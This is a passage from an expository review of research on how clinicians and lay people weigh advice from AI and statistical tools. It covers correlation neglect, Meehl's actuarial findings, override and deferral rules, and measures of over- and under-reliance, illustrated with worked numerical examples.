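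Amin and colleagues study correlation neglect, the common mistake of treating two sources as independent when both draw on the same evidence. In their model, a person and an AI system each see some of the clues from the same pool, and the overlap is the share of the AI's clues that the person already has. Suppose a doctor and an AI each have ten clues, and five are the same. The AI can add at most five clues' worth of information, but a doctor who neglects the overlap will count all ten of the AI's clues and so give too much weight to the five they both have.

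Seeing the AI's output could never make a person's judgements worse, on average, if she allowed for the overlap correctly, but in the model it can if she neglects it. A person who neglects the overlap still benefits when it is low. When it is moderate, a weak AI makes her judgements worse, and only a stronger one improves them. When it is high, she should never combine her own judgement with the AI's output, and should instead use whichever is more accurate alone.

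Amin and colleagues also conclude that if AI keeps improving and people never learn to use it better, letting the AI decide alone will eventually be the most accurate option. That conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that people never learn. For example, a doctor who has learned that the software's output is based on the same scan she is reading can give less weight to its agreement with her.

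Treating an algorithm's output as independent of one's own judgment may be a bigger mistake for an expert than for a novice. An ophthalmologist who examines the same photograph as IDx-DR already has most of the software's evidence, so she should gain little confidence when it agrees with her. The same assumption would be a smaller error for a family doctor who relies on the patient's history instead of the photograph.

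### Broken legs and false exceptions

Now suppose the clinician who is right in 70% of cases is 95% sure about the patient in front of her, and the tool gives the opposite answer. Her odds are 19 to 1 and the tool's are still 9 to 1. The combined odds are 19 to 9 in her favour, or a probability of about 68%. Weighing the two judgements therefore leads to her answer, while replacing her judgement with the tool's leads to the less probable one.

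Over many patients, the gain is likely to be modest. If she is this sure in a fifth of her cases and overrules the tool only in those, she will be right 91% of the time, compared with the tool's 90%. This assumes that the tool is equally accurate whether or not she is this sure, and that she is right in 95% of the cases in which she feels 95% sure. If she is right in only 80% of them, the odds favour the tool's answer by 9 to 4, and overruling it will make her less accurate.

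The psychologist Paul Meehl raised this issue in his 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) retells Meehl's best-known example. A statistical table shows that a certain professor goes to the cinema on 90% of Fridays, but this Friday he has a broken leg. Anyone who knows about the leg should put the probability that he goes near zero. In Bayes' rule, the odds that he goes start at 9 to 1. If men who go to the cinema were a thousand times less likely to have a broken leg than men who stay at home, the probability would fall below 1%.

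Few things a clinician notices are as strong evidence as a broken leg. If the odds are 9 to 1 that a tool's answer is correct, she needs additional evidence with a likelihood ratio of more than 9 in the other direction to overturn it. A tired expression that is twice as common in ill patients as in healthy ones would only reduce the probability that a negative answer is correct from 90% to about 82%.

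Meehl accepted that clinicians may spot real exceptions. But he argued that if a clinician says "This time I'm surer", we should check how often she was right when she said so before, and ignore her if she did worse than the actuarial table. In a 1989 review, Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Meehl concluded that clinicians who are free to override a formula find too many exceptions, so their wrong corrections outnumber their right ones.

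Recht summarises the wider evidence comparing formulas with clinicians. The earliest study Meehl found was by the sociologist Ernest Burgess, who in the 1920s scored Illinois prisoners by counting how many of 21 favourable factors each had. His count was about as good as the better of two prison psychiatrists at identifying men who would violate parole, and slightly better than either at identifying men who would not. A later review by Grove and colleagues covered 136 such comparisons. Formulas were at least five percentage points more accurate in 46% of them and roughly equal in 48%. Clinicians were clearly better in fewer than 6%.

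Recht argues that Meehl's result is close to true by definition. Meehl compared clinicians and formulas that had the same data, and judged them by their average success. Among people whose recorded data are identical, the prediction that scores best on average depends only on how often the outcome occurs in that group. A good statistical rule estimates this frequency, so a clinician can beat it only by luck or when the rule is badly made or out of date.

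Grove and colleagues' figures give a doctor a reason to be wary of overruling a tool when she has merely formed a different impression of the same facts. They don't show that she should ignore information the tool lacks, just as the table lacks any information about the professor's broken leg.

Campagner and colleagues quantified overrides in seven studies where clinicians gave a diagnosis, saw an AI system's answer and then gave a final diagnosis. They counted an override when a clinician kept her first diagnosis although the AI disagreed.

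| Study | Clinicians alone | AI alone | Clinicians with AI | Right overrides | Wrong overrides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee lesions (MRI) | 76% | 80% | 77% | 202 | 238 |
| Heart tracings (ECG) | 59% | 70% | 66% | 71 | 102 |
| Bleeding risk (colonoscopy) | 73% | 83% | 78% | 410 | 649 |
| Small-bowel lesions (capsule camera) | 78% | 81% | 80% | 336 | 350 |
| Ulcerative colitis (endoscopy) | 83% | 80% | 84% | 494 | 345 |
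| Colorectal lesions (video) | 77% | 73% | 80% | 954 | 251 |
| Spinal fractures (X-ray) | 79% | 78% | 88% | 45 | 9 |

The first four studies fit what Dawes, Faust and Meehl found. Wrong overrides outnumbered right ones, and clinicians with the AI did worse than the AI alone. Campagner and colleagues prove that if clinicians always accept an answer on which they and the AI agree, the combination beats the AI exactly when right overrides outnumber wrong ones. They also prove that it beats the clinicians alone exactly when right switches to the AI's answer outnumber wrong ones.

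In the last three studies, the combination did better than either party alone. But in all three, the clinicians alone were more accurate than the AI, though only by a point in the X-ray study. So none of the seven studies shows clinicians improving on a source that was better than they were, which is the situation the track-record argument is about. Five of the studies, including the one on ulcerative colitis, also used a simulated AI, which may not have made mistakes on the same cases as a real product would.

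In the first four studies, clinicians seem to have overruled the AI often but been poor at choosing when to do it. In each study, they kept their first answer in most of the cases where the AI disagreed. In the bleeding study, they kept it 1,059 times and switched 451 times. These counts, reported by Campagner and colleagues, don't fit well with their description of the pattern as a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting it.

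### Rules that divide the cases

If people are poor at choosing when to override a tool, a clinic can decide in advance whose judgement will count for which patients. This limits which cases the clinic relies on the tool for, rather than how much weight the output gets in each case. Under a deferral rule, the software decides some cases and passes the rest to a person. The chest X-ray tool tested on Finnish images works this way.

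Many deferral rules use the software's confidence. Suppose the tool that is right in 90% of cases is highly confident in 70% of them, and right in 96% of those. In the remaining 30%, it is right 76% of the time. If these remaining cases go to the clinician and she is right in only 70% of them, overall accuracy falls from 90% to about 88%. If she is right in 85% of them, it rises to about 93%. The tool's low confidence is therefore not enough to justify deferral, because the same patients may be even harder for the clinician. The rule also depends on the tool's confidence being accurate, so Hanhart and Zohar's warning about badly calibrated scores applies here too.

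The deferral methods that Amin and colleagues review discard evidence, because only one party's judgement counts in each case and the software passes on a case without sharing what it has found. Suppose the clinician who is right in 85% of the difficult cases could also see the tool's answer, and their errors were independent. She would still do best to keep her own answer every time, but she would be about 95% confident in it when the tool agreed and only 64% confident when it disagreed, and she could order another test when they disagreed. However, a clinician who never sees the tool's answer can't give it too much weight or count shared evidence twice.

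An ideal rule would send each case to whichever party would get it right. No real rule can do this, and Campagner and colleagues cite work by De Toni and colleagues showing that it is generally infeasible even to compute the deferral rule that makes the best use of both parties. The ideal is still useful as a standard of comparison. *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) distinguishes comparing a combination with the single party that is best on average from comparing it with the best available prediction in each case.

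The two standards can lead to opposite conclusions. Suppose a tool estimates one patient's risk exactly and is 10 points out for another, while a doctor does the reverse. The average of their estimates is 5 points out for both patients. Its mean squared error is 25, compared with 50 for the tool or the doctor alone, so averaging looks like a success. But for each patient, either the tool's or the doctor's estimate was exact, and therefore better than the average.

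### Asking another doctor

In *Responsibility, second opinions and peer-disagreement*, Kempt and Nagel (2021) propose another rule, which they call the rule of disagreement. Under this rule, a physician must get a second opinion from another physician if an AI system's diagnosis contradicts hers, but need do nothing more if it agrees.

Kempt and Nagel's reasons concern responsibility more than accuracy. Two doctors who disagree are peers and can exchange reasons, but a doctor can't do this with software, as Hanhart and Zohar also note. A physician can't confirm the software's diagnosis if she adopts it, or fully explain why it is wrong if she rejects it. Kempt and Nagel compare the software to a colleague with an excellent record who gives a different diagnosis and then dies before anyone can discuss it. In their view, the physician may not simply adopt the dead colleague's diagnosis, because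 he can no longer take responsibility for it.

The comparison supports their claim about who should answer for the decision, but it does not show that the diagnosis is any weaker as evidence, because the colleague's record is as good as it was when he was alive.

The rule works best when the doctors are about as accurate as the tool. If the tool is right in 90% of cases and two physicians are each right in 70%, with independent errors, the first physician and the tool will disagree on 340 of 1,000 patients. Letting the second physician settle those cases makes 868 of the 1,000 diagnoses right. The first physician alone would get 700 right, but following the tool every time would give 900. Even when both physicians oppose the tool, its answer is still about 62% likely to be right. If all three are instead right in 80% of cases, the rule gets 896 diagnoses right, compared with 800 for any of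 them alone.

The second opinion is more useful if the physicians weigh it instead of counting votes. In the first example, the second physician agrees with the tool for 210 of the 340 patients. For those patients, the tool's answer is 90% likely to be right, which is enough for an action with a threshold of 85%. The other 130 patients need a further test.

The rule also treats agreement as confirmation. *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine* (Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma, 2026) criticises the assumption that a case is unproblematic whenever the clinician and the AI agree. The figures on shared errors support this criticism. If the clinician shares all the tool's errors, one in eight agreed answers is wrong, and the rule would send none of those patients to a second doctor.

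Kempt and Nagel recognise a related danger in their own summary, *Meeting the challenges of using automated second opinions*. If the physician sees the system's diagnosis first, she may work backwards to a matching one, and her agreement with the system would then be worth very little. One remedy they suggest is a system that shows its diagnosis only after the physician has committed to hers.

Pozzi and colleagues also point out that a second opinion from a colleague takes time and may differ from both the physician's view and the AI system's. They imagine a 75-year-old patient with a small blood clot in the lung and a history of internal bleeding. An AI system recommends a full dose of blood thinners, which would treat the clot but make bleeding more likely. The physician, Dr Parker, prefers to monitor the patient closely without treatment. Waiting for a colleague could be dangerous, and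 the colleague might suggest yet another treatment. Pozzi and colleagues suggest that the system's recommendation might instead lead Dr Parker to a short course of blood thinners, which carries a lower risk of bleeding.

The system's output matches Dr Parker's view that there is a clot, so the disagreement is largely about the threshold for treating it. The patient's history of bleeding raises that threshold, because treatment could do this patient more harm than most. The patient has also had bad experiences with blood thinners and is worried about taking them again. A better estimate of the danger from the clot would help Dr Parker, but she would still need to ask how much risk of another bleed the patient is willing to accept.

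## How partial reliance is measured

To judge whether people give an output the weight it deserves, researchers first have to measure how much weight people give it. They can ask people what they think of a tool or compare people's answers with the tool's. The two methods can give quite different impressions of the same person.

### Trust ratings and stated intentions

A questionnaire is the simplest instrument. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, had 200 people judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, with advice from software. Afterwards, participants rated four statements, including "The AI can be trusted to provide reliable support" and "I trust the AI to keep my best interests in mind," on a seven-point scale.

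These two statements fit different accounts of trust. The first is about reliability, which Ryan would say is a matter of reliance rather than trust. The second is close to Hardin's idea that we trust people who take our interests into account. Participants tended to answer all four statements alike, so the scale is consistent, but that doesn't show which attitude it measures. Someone who thinks software has no concern for anybody's interests could reject the second statement and still follow every output.

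Schemmer and colleagues treat trust as an attitude and reliance as behaviour. A customer may distrust a bank adviser but still decide that the advice is the best option available. Another may trust the adviser in general but reject a particular suggestion. In the hotel experiment, half the participants also saw which words had influenced the software. This raised the share of mistakes they corrected after receiving correct advice, from 30% to 39%. The average trust rating was almost the same in both groups (4.45 without the highlighted words and 4.40 with them), so the questionnaire alone would not have revealed the change in behaviour.

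Participants who reported more trust were more likely to switch to the advice, whether it was right or wrong, though both links were weak. Participants rated their trust only once, after 16 reviews, so the ratings can't show which outputs anyone relied on.

Other researchers ask people how willing they would be to rely on a system for future decisions. In *Neither Replacement nor Panacea*, Figliè, Caputo and colleagues (2026) compared a chat interface with a dashboard of charts in an experiment with 134 industrial decision-makers. They used this measure because a dashboard makes no recommendation that users could accept or reject. The chat interface reduced mental workload overall, but participants did not prefer it as the sole basis for future decisions.

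Figliè and colleagues describe this intention as coming before reliance. A manager who says she would rely on the chat interface has not yet risked anything on its answers. She may also predict her own behaviour badly, for instance because she hasn't imagined having to decide in five minutes.

### The judge-advisor design

To observe reliance directly, researchers need some idea of what a person would have done without the tool. The judge-advisor design, which psychologists developed to study advice between people, provides this by having the participant (the "judge") give one answer before seeing the advice and a final answer afterwards. With the German breast-screening software that has a safety net, the radiologist similarly reads the mammogram before any alert appears.

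If the participant changes her answer to match the advice, the advice was probably pivotal, but the design doesn't show whether it was decisive. To test that, a researcher would also have to vary the other evidence, for example by giving some participants the same advice with a laboratory result that contradicts it.

People may also change an answer simply because they looked at the question twice. A comparison group that answers twice without advice would show how often this happens.

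Giving a first answer may also change how people respond to advice. Schemmer and colleagues note that participants may become attached to their first answer, or may be better prepared to spot a mistake in the software's output. Either could make them follow the software less than they would if they saw its output straight away, as many users do at work. Researchers can instead show participants the advice at once and estimate their unaided answers from those of people who worked alone. This leaves participants' behaviour undisturbed, but researchers can then only guess what each participant would have answered without the advice.

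### Weight of advice

When the answers are numbers, the usual measure is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) ÷ (advice − first answer)

The weight of advice is the most direct measure of reliance limited in weight. It is how far a person moves from their first estimate toward the advice, as a fraction of the gap between the two. If a doctor puts a patient's risk of sepsis at 40%, a tool puts it at 60%, and she settles on 45%, she has moved 5 of a possible 20 points, so the weight of advice is 0.25. A weight of 0 means she ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means she adopted it completely.

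The formula gives no value when the advice equals the first answer, because the distance between them is zero. The doctor may still have relied on the tool, for example by cancelling a blood test because its estimate matched hers. Small distances can also produce misleading values. If the tool's estimate had been 42% and she had moved to 45%, her weight of advice would be 2.5, which suggests extreme reliance although she has moved by the same 5 points as before.

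People can also move past the advice or away from it. If the doctor starts at 40%, sees 60% and finishes at 65%, the weight is 1.25. If she finishes at 35%, it is −0.25. Researchers often limit such values to the range from 0 to 1 or exclude them. Some versions of the formula use only the size of each movement, so moving 5 points away from the advice gives the same weight as moving 5 points toward it.

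It can be reasonable for a person's final estimate to go beyond the advice. In Amin and colleagues' example of a rare disease, two independent positive judgements make the disease far more probable than one does. If the doctor and the AI system each reported the 6.5% that a single positive judgement justifies, the doctor should raise her estimate far above 6.5%, but the weight of advice would be undefined because her first estimate and the advice were the same.

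The measure also requires the advice to be on the same scale as the answer. A label such as "disease detected" is not a probability, and a researcher who counted it as 100% would get misleading results. In the earlier example of a disease that affects 2% of a clinic's patients, a doctor who follows Bayes' rule exactly should move from 2% to about 27% after a positive result. Her weight of advice would be only about 0.26, even though she accepted everything the tool's accuracy figures imply.

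An average weight of advice can hide how individuals use the advice. Suppose ten doctors each estimate a patient's risk at 40% and then see a tool's estimate of 60%. Their average weight of advice is 0.5 whether five keep their own estimate and five adopt the tool's, or all ten settle on 50%. The psychologists Jack Soll and Richard Larrick argued in *Strategies for Revising Judgment* (2009) that this matters for research on advice, because people often choose one of two estimates instead of averaging them. If the true risk is 50%, the doctors who average are right and those who choose are off by 10 points. Choosing works better when one source is much more accurate and people can tell which one it is.

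The same problem arises with one person's average over many patients. A doctor who adopts the tool's estimate for everyone under 60 and ignores it for everyone older might average 0.5, the same as a doctor who always moves her own estimate halfway to the tool's. The first doctor has limited the scope of her reliance, while the second has limited the weight she gives the tool. A chart of the individual values would show the difference, because the first doctor's values would be at 0 and 1 and the second's would all be at 0.5.

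Even a complete set of values doesn't show whether the doctor gave the advice the right weight. A weight of 0.25 may be too high for the first Epic sepsis model and too low for a much better tool.

### Agreement and switching

Many tools give yes-or-no answers, so a user can't move partway toward the tool's answer. Researchers instead count how often people agree with the tool. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) defines the agreement fraction as the share of all final answers that match the tool's, and the switch fraction as the share of initial disagreements in which the person changes to the tool's answer.

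In a hypothetical example, a doctor classifies 100 retinal photographs as showing disease or not, then sees a tool's answer for each. The doctor and the tool initially agree on 60 photographs and are right about 54 of them. On the other 40, the tool is right 30 times and the doctor 10 times. She switches to the tool's answer on 21 of these 40 and keeps her own answer on all 60 where they agreed.

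Her agreement fraction is 81%, but this greatly overstates the tool's influence because she already agreed with it on 60% of the photographs before seeing any output. Her switch fraction, 21 out of 40 or about 53%, is a better measure of that influence.

The switch fraction doesn't show whether the doctor switched at the right times. Suppose 18 of her 21 switches are to right answers, and she correctly keeps her own answer on seven other photographs. She is then right on 25 of the 40 disputed photographs. Another doctor could also switch 21 times, but on all ten photographs where the tool is wrong and only 11 of the 30 where it is right. That doctor would have the same switch fraction but be right on only 11 of the 40.

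Final accuracy measures the quality of a doctor's decisions, not how much the doctor relies on the tool. A doctor who ignores a poor tool and a doctor who follows an excellent one may both be right about nine patients in ten. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* argues that the literature often conflates decision quality with reliance.

### Right and wrong advice

Schemmer and colleagues use two ratios, both restricted to cases in which the person and the tool first disagree:

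- Relative AI reliance is the share of cases in which the person switches to the tool's answer, out of those in which she was wrong and the tool was right.
- Relative self-reliance is the share of cases in which she keeps her own answer, out of those in which she was right and the tool was wrong.

The first doctor's relative AI reliance is 18 out of 30, or 60%, and her relative self-reliance is 7 out of 10, or 70%. The second doctor's figures are 37% and 0%. Low relative AI reliance indicates under-reliance, and low relative self-reliance indicates over-reliance. One person can show both, as the first doctor does by rejecting right advice 12 times and accepting wrong advice three times.

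These counts also show whether the doctor and the tool do better together than either does alone. The first doctor classifies 64 of the 100 photographs correctly on her own and 79 with the tool's help, but the tool alone would get 84 right. To do better than the tool, she would need more correct refusals to switch than incorrect ones, and she has seven correct and 12 incorrect. Campagner and colleagues derive the same condition for overrides.

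Schemmer and colleagues define reliance as appropriate only if the person with the tool outperforms both the person alone and the tool alone. By that definition, neither the first doctor nor the participants in the hotel experiment relied on the tool appropriately. The definition can be harsh when a tool's errors follow no recognisable pattern. Schemmer and colleagues accept that people should then follow whichever is more accurate on average, themselves or the tool. Someone who does this with a tool more accurate than she is will match its performance but never exceed it, so she can't meet the definition even though she is behaving sensibly.

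Schemmer and colleagues exclude from the ratios any case in which the person and the tool agree from the start, because an unchanged answer can't show whether the person relied on the tool or on herself. This is a fair reason, but the ratios therefore miss people who check less because the tool agreed with them. To detect this reliance, researchers would need to record what people check and how long they spend on it. Schemmer and colleagues did ask participants how confident they were before and after the advice, which gives some indication of its effect when the answer stays the same.

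### Relying too often and relying on the wrong cases

A doctor can lose accuracy by following a tool too rarely or too often, or by following it on the wrong patients. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) separates these mistakes. It starts with the reliance level, the probability that a person adopts the tool's answer when it differs from their own. This is the switch fraction expressed as a probability.

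The appropriate level of reliance is that of an imaginary decision-maker who sees the same case and both the person's and the algorithm's answers, knows how often each is right in similar cases, and always chooses the answer with the better expected result. A person who relies on the algorithm more than this over-relies, and one who relies on it less under-relies.

Suppose that 30 of the 40 disputed photographs are clear and 10 are blurred. The tool is right about 27 of the clear ones but only three of the blurred ones, and the doctor is right about the rest. The calculation then has four steps:

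1. Find the baseline, which is the best result from always following the same party. Always following the tool gives 30 right answers.
2. Find the benchmark, which is the ideal decision-maker's result. Following the tool on clear photographs and the doctor on blurred ones gives 27 + 7 = 34 right answers, with a reliance level of 75%.
3. Find the best result possible at the doctor's own reliance level. She switches 21 times, so she would do best to make all 21 switches on clear photographs, which gives about 26.8 right answers on average.
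4. Compare these figures with her actual result of 25.

The gap between 34 and 26.8 is her reliance loss, or what she loses by following the tool too rarely. The gap between 26.8 and 25 is her discrimination loss, or what she loses by following it on the wrong photographs. Guo and colleagues divide both by the gap between the benchmark and the baseline, here 4, to compare different experiments. Her losses are then 1.8 and 0.45, so most of her loss comes from following the tool too rarely.

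Suppose a doctor turns to the tool whenever she can't make out the photograph. She follows it on all ten blurred photographs and on 20 of the clear ones. Her reliance level is right at 75%, so she has no reliance loss, but she can expect only 22 right answers. The shortfall of 12 is all discrimination loss. She needs to learn that the tool does badly on blurred photographs, and telling her to trust it more or less overall would not help.

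This distinction changes the interpretation of some earlier experiments. Bansal and colleagues tested whether explanations helped people use an AI system's answers to law school admission test questions. They found no clear improvement and suspected that explanations had led people to rely on the system too much. Guo and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that participants did over-rely, but that this hurt their performance very little. Their performance suffered far more because they followed the system on the wrong questions.

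Guo and colleagues also reanalyzed a study in which Fogliato and colleagues asked people to predict whether defendants would be arrested again. Some participants made a prediction before seeing the software's, as in the judge-advisor design, while others saw the software's prediction immediately. According to the reanalysis, those who answered first had a lower reliance loss but a slightly higher discrimination loss. Answering first seems to have brought the rate of reliance closer to the right level without helping people tell good predictions from bad ones.

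The framework can also weight mistakes by how serious they are. The example above counts right answers, but a researcher could count a missed case of retinopathy as 19 times worse than a needless referral. Schemmer and colleagues' ratios treat all mistakes as equal. Guo and colleagues also object that a simple count of mistakes leaves out how close the doctor and the tool were in their chances of being right. Following the tool when it is slightly less likely to be right than the doctor does little harm on average, but following it on a photograph that it almost always gets wrong does a lot.

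The framework's main limitation for studying partial reliance is that it allows only two choices, the person's answer or the tool's. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that with numerical answers people will often settle somewhere in between, and leave this to future work. Their definition of reliance therefore gives no level for the sepsis doctor who moved from 40% to 45%. Ferrario's example of Bob is also limited to two choices.

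### Recent practice

Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments that measured appropriate reliance on AI through people's behaviour. They sort the definitions into three views. Ten studies used the traditional view, which compares only the tool's advice with the person's final answer. Another ten used the "appropriateness" view, which Schemmer and colleagues proposed. The remaining two used the "dominance" view, which is based on whether the tool's influence did good or harm. The table shows how each view classifies some common cases.

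| First answer | Advice | Final answer | Traditional view | Appropriateness view | Dominance view |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct AI reliance | Beneficial over-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance | Incorrect self-reliance | Detrimental self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct self-reliance | Beneficial self-reliance |
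| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Incorrect AI reliance | Detrimental over-reliance |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Not counted | Detrimental reliance |

The first row is the most confusing. A person who replaces their own wrong answer with the tool's right one shows appropriate reliance under the traditional view but "beneficial over-reliance" under the dominance view.

The definitions produce very different numbers for the same behaviour. The first doctor's final answer matches the tool's on nine of the 16 photographs that the tool gets wrong, so her over-reliance is 56% on the traditional view. She had already made six of those nine mistakes on her own. Schemmer and colleagues' definition leaves those six out, so she over-relies in three cases out of ten, or 30%. Raees and Papangelis also give a formula that divides the three wrong switches by all 40 initial disagreements,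 which gives 7.5%. A reader who finds "over-reliance" of 56% in one paper and 7.5% in another can't tell who relied more without checking the formulas.

Researchers also disagree about when an acceptance rate is too high. Figliè and colleagues list three tests in use. Reliance may count as excessive if people accept the tool's suggestions more often than the tool is right, if they accept wrong suggestions more often than right ones, or if they give up right answers for wrong advice more often than they give up wrong answers for right advice. The first doctor passes all three. The first test is poor, however, because it can penalise the best strategy. A doctor who can't tell when a tool more accurate than she is gets a case wrong should accept every suggestion, but this test would count her 100% acceptance rate as excessive.

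In 20 of the 22 studies, participants answered before they saw the advice in at least part of the experiment, so most of the evidence comes from people who had already committed to an answer. Twenty studies used novices, mostly online workers, and in about 45% of the studies the task was unrelated to the participants' expertise. A measure that works well for novices sorting hotel reviews may work less well for ophthalmologists, who have more evidence of their own and more to lose from a mistake. Seven studies used a simulated AI, whose mistakes may not resemble those of a real product.

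Nearly all these measures assume that the tool gives a single answer. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, point out that a language model may give arguments for two options without recommending either. A user might accept one argument but reject the option it supports, and neither "agreed" nor "switched" describes this well. They suggest measuring how much of the model's text remains in the user's final text, and how the model's influence develops over a conversation. Such measures detect copying more easily than persuasion, since a user who puts the model's idea in her own words may leave little of the original text.

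Ibrahim and colleagues also recommend recording whether users open the sources that a model cites. For a diagnostic tool, the equivalent would be recording whether the doctor opens the photograph. This would measure limits on checking, which neither the weight of advice nor the switch fraction measures.

### Sensible reliance on advice that proved false

Most of these measures label a case once the right answer is known. In the example of clear and blurred photographs, the ideal decision-maker follows the tool on 30 photographs, and the tool is wrong on three of them. Schemmer and colleagues' method counts these three as over-reliance. It also counts three blurred photographs on which the tool happens to be right as under-reliance. Her ratios are therefore 90% and 70%, although nobody with the same information could have done better. The first doctor also has a relative self-reliance of 70%,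 so that ratio alone does not distinguish a mediocre user from an ideal one.

Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, distinguish "outcome-graded" from "strategy-graded" reliance. Outcome-graded reliance is judged by whether the advice turned out to be right, and strategy-graded reliance by whether the tool could be expected to do better than the person in that kind of case. For example, if a tool is right on nine in ten clear photographs and a doctor is right less often, a doctor who follows the tool on a clear photograph has relied on it appropriately by the strategy-graded standard, even if the tool is wrong that time.

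The hotel experiment shows how much the choice can matter. The software was right about 86% of reviews in general, but Schemmer and colleagues selected reviews so that it was right about only half of those in the experiment, and they did not tell participants how accurate it was. If a participant had known the 86% figure, and had also known that people barely beat chance at this task, her best strategy would have been to follow the software every time. She would then have scored 100% for relative AI reliance but 0% for relative self-reliance, which would have made her look far too trusting.

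Guo and colleagues' framework is a form of strategy grading, but it is hard to apply without hindsight. To know how often the tool is right "in cases like this one", a researcher has to decide which cases are alike. If every case is treated as unique, the ideal decision-maker effectively knows the right answer to each, and strategy grading becomes outcome grading. Guo and colleagues use this method to calculate an upper limit on what anyone could achieve. For a lower limit, they group similar cases and calculate how often each party is right within a group. They report that their conclusions hold with both methods.

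The ideal decision-maker also knows the true accuracy rates, which a real user may not. If a developer overstates a tool's accuracy, a doctor who believes the published figure may follow the tool too often, and Guo and colleagues' method would measure a reliance loss. The loss is real, because her patients do worse than they could have. But she wasn't necessarily careless, and whoever published the false figure may deserve most of the blame.

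Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that, for open-ended advice, over-reliance could mean relying on a language model and not achieving the desired outcome. By this definition, someone who took sound career advice from a model and then lost her job in a recession would have over-relied on it. When they sorted reports of AI incidents, however, they defined over-reliance as relying on a system without adequate verification or supervision. This second definition is fairer to users because it depends on what they did rather than on how things turned out.

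Outcomes are still useful for measuring reliance over many cases, where good and bad luck tend to even out, but they are much less useful for a single patient. In the IDx-DR trial, about 4% of negative results were wrong. A hospital that counted every such miss as over-reliance would fault doctors for accepting a result that was nearly always right. To judge whether a particular doctor relied on the tool too heavily, the hospital would have to ask what she could have known when she accepted the result, such as whether the photograph was blurred or the patient had already reported vision loss.

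## How people weigh algorithmic advice in experiments

Someone who receives advice from an algorithm can adopt it, ignore it or move part of the way toward it. Psychologists have observed all three, and how often they see each depends partly on which options an experiment offers. Most participants were students or online workers who predicted things like exam results, so the findings concern how people use advice in general more than how any profession uses it.

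### Avoiding a model after seeing its mistakes

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, asked people to bet money on either a statistical model or a human forecaster. In the first of five experiments, 361 participants acted as business school admissions officers. They saw eight facts about each applicant, such as test scores and work experience, and predicted, as a percentile, how well the applicant had done compared with classmates. The model made predictions from the same facts.

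First, one group saw 15 of the model's predictions alongside the true results. A second group made 15 predictions of their own and learned how accurate they were, a third group did both, and a control group did neither. Everyone then chose whether their bonus would depend on the model's predictions or their own for ten more applicants. The bonus was $1 for each prediction within five percentiles of the truth.

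Participants would have earned an average of $1.78 by using the model's forecasts, compared with $1.38 by using their own. Yet people who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it than people who had not. The same happened when 410 people, and then another 1,036, ranked American states by their number of departing airline passengers, although human errors on that task were nearly twice as large as the model's.

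Of the participants who saw both forecasters' results, 83% saw the model do better. Yet in three of the four experiments with a comparison group, those who saw the model do better were clearly less likely to choose it than people who had never seen it perform. In the fourth, the smaller airline experiment, the difference could have been due to chance.

In the admissions experiment, participants' average confidence in the model was 3.04 out of 5 in the control group and 2.49 among those who had seen only the model's results. Average confidence in their own forecasts was 2.70 in the control group and 2.47 among those who had seen only their own results, a difference that could be due to chance. Some loss of confidence in the model was reasonable, since anyone who had expected near-perfect forecasts learned that the model was off by about 23 percentiles on average. But participants' own forecasts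 were off by about 27, and those who saw both sets of results could have compared them.

Participants had to use one source for every forecast, so these experiments can't show how much weight they would have given the model if they had been free to combine it with the other source. A person who would have averaged the two forecasts had to reject one, and may appear less willing to use the model than she was.

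### The same advice with two labels

In *Algorithm Appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) used the judge-advisor design, which lets people move part of the way towards the advice. In one experiment, 202 people guessed a man's weight from a photograph. All of them then saw an estimate of 163 pounds, one pound below his true weight. Some read that an algorithm had calculated it, and others read that it was the average guess of earlier participants. The average weight of advice was 0.45 with the algorithm label and 0.30 with the human one. Participants also gave more weight to advice labelled as algorithmic when they predicted how songs would place in the charts (0.37 compared with 0.21) and how attractive one stranger would find another (0.38 compared with 0.26).

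These averages are well short of full adoption, but individuals varied a lot. In the photograph experiment, the fraction by which participants moved toward the estimate had a standard deviation of 0.37 when it was labeled as an algorithm's. The standard deviation would have been about 0.50 if everyone had either ignored the estimate or adopted it completely, so at least some participants must have moved partway.

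Both groups probably moved too little toward the advice. The usual recommendation is to move halfway toward the advice of one randomly chosen person. This estimate was the average of more than 400 people's guesses, so it deserved more than half the weight under either label.

Participants in the attraction experiment gave algorithmic advice 11 percentage points more weight than human advice. When Logg and colleagues described the experiment to 119 researchers, many of them experts on judgement and decision-making, the average prediction was that people would give human advice 14 points more weight than algorithmic advice.

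The two sets of findings conflict less than the papers' titles suggest. Logg and colleagues did not show participants any record of the algorithm's mistakes, and in most of their experiments the alternative to the algorithm was advice from strangers. In another experiment, they reused the airline task from *Algorithm Aversion*, again without showing how the model had performed. There, 88% of participants chose the model's forecast over another participant's, and 66% chose it over their own. People seem fairly willing to use algorithms at first, less willing after seeing them make errors, and least willing when the alternative is their own judgement.

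Of these situations, a doctor using a diagnostic tool is in the one least favourable to relying on algorithmic advice, because she has her own opinion and will eventually see the tool make mistakes. Experience may also reduce the weight people give to advice. Logg and colleagues compared 70 US national security professionals with 301 online participants on several estimates and forecasts. The professionals relied less on algorithmic advice, which reduced their accuracy.

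### Why people judge an algorithm's mistakes harshly

In seven studies, Reich, Kaju and Maglio (2022) found that consumers avoid algorithmic advice partly because they assume that algorithms, unlike people, can't learn from their mistakes. They suggest countering this by emphasising that algorithms can learn. That would be sound advice for a system that improves with use, but it would mislead a doctor whose diagnostic software doesn't change between updates.

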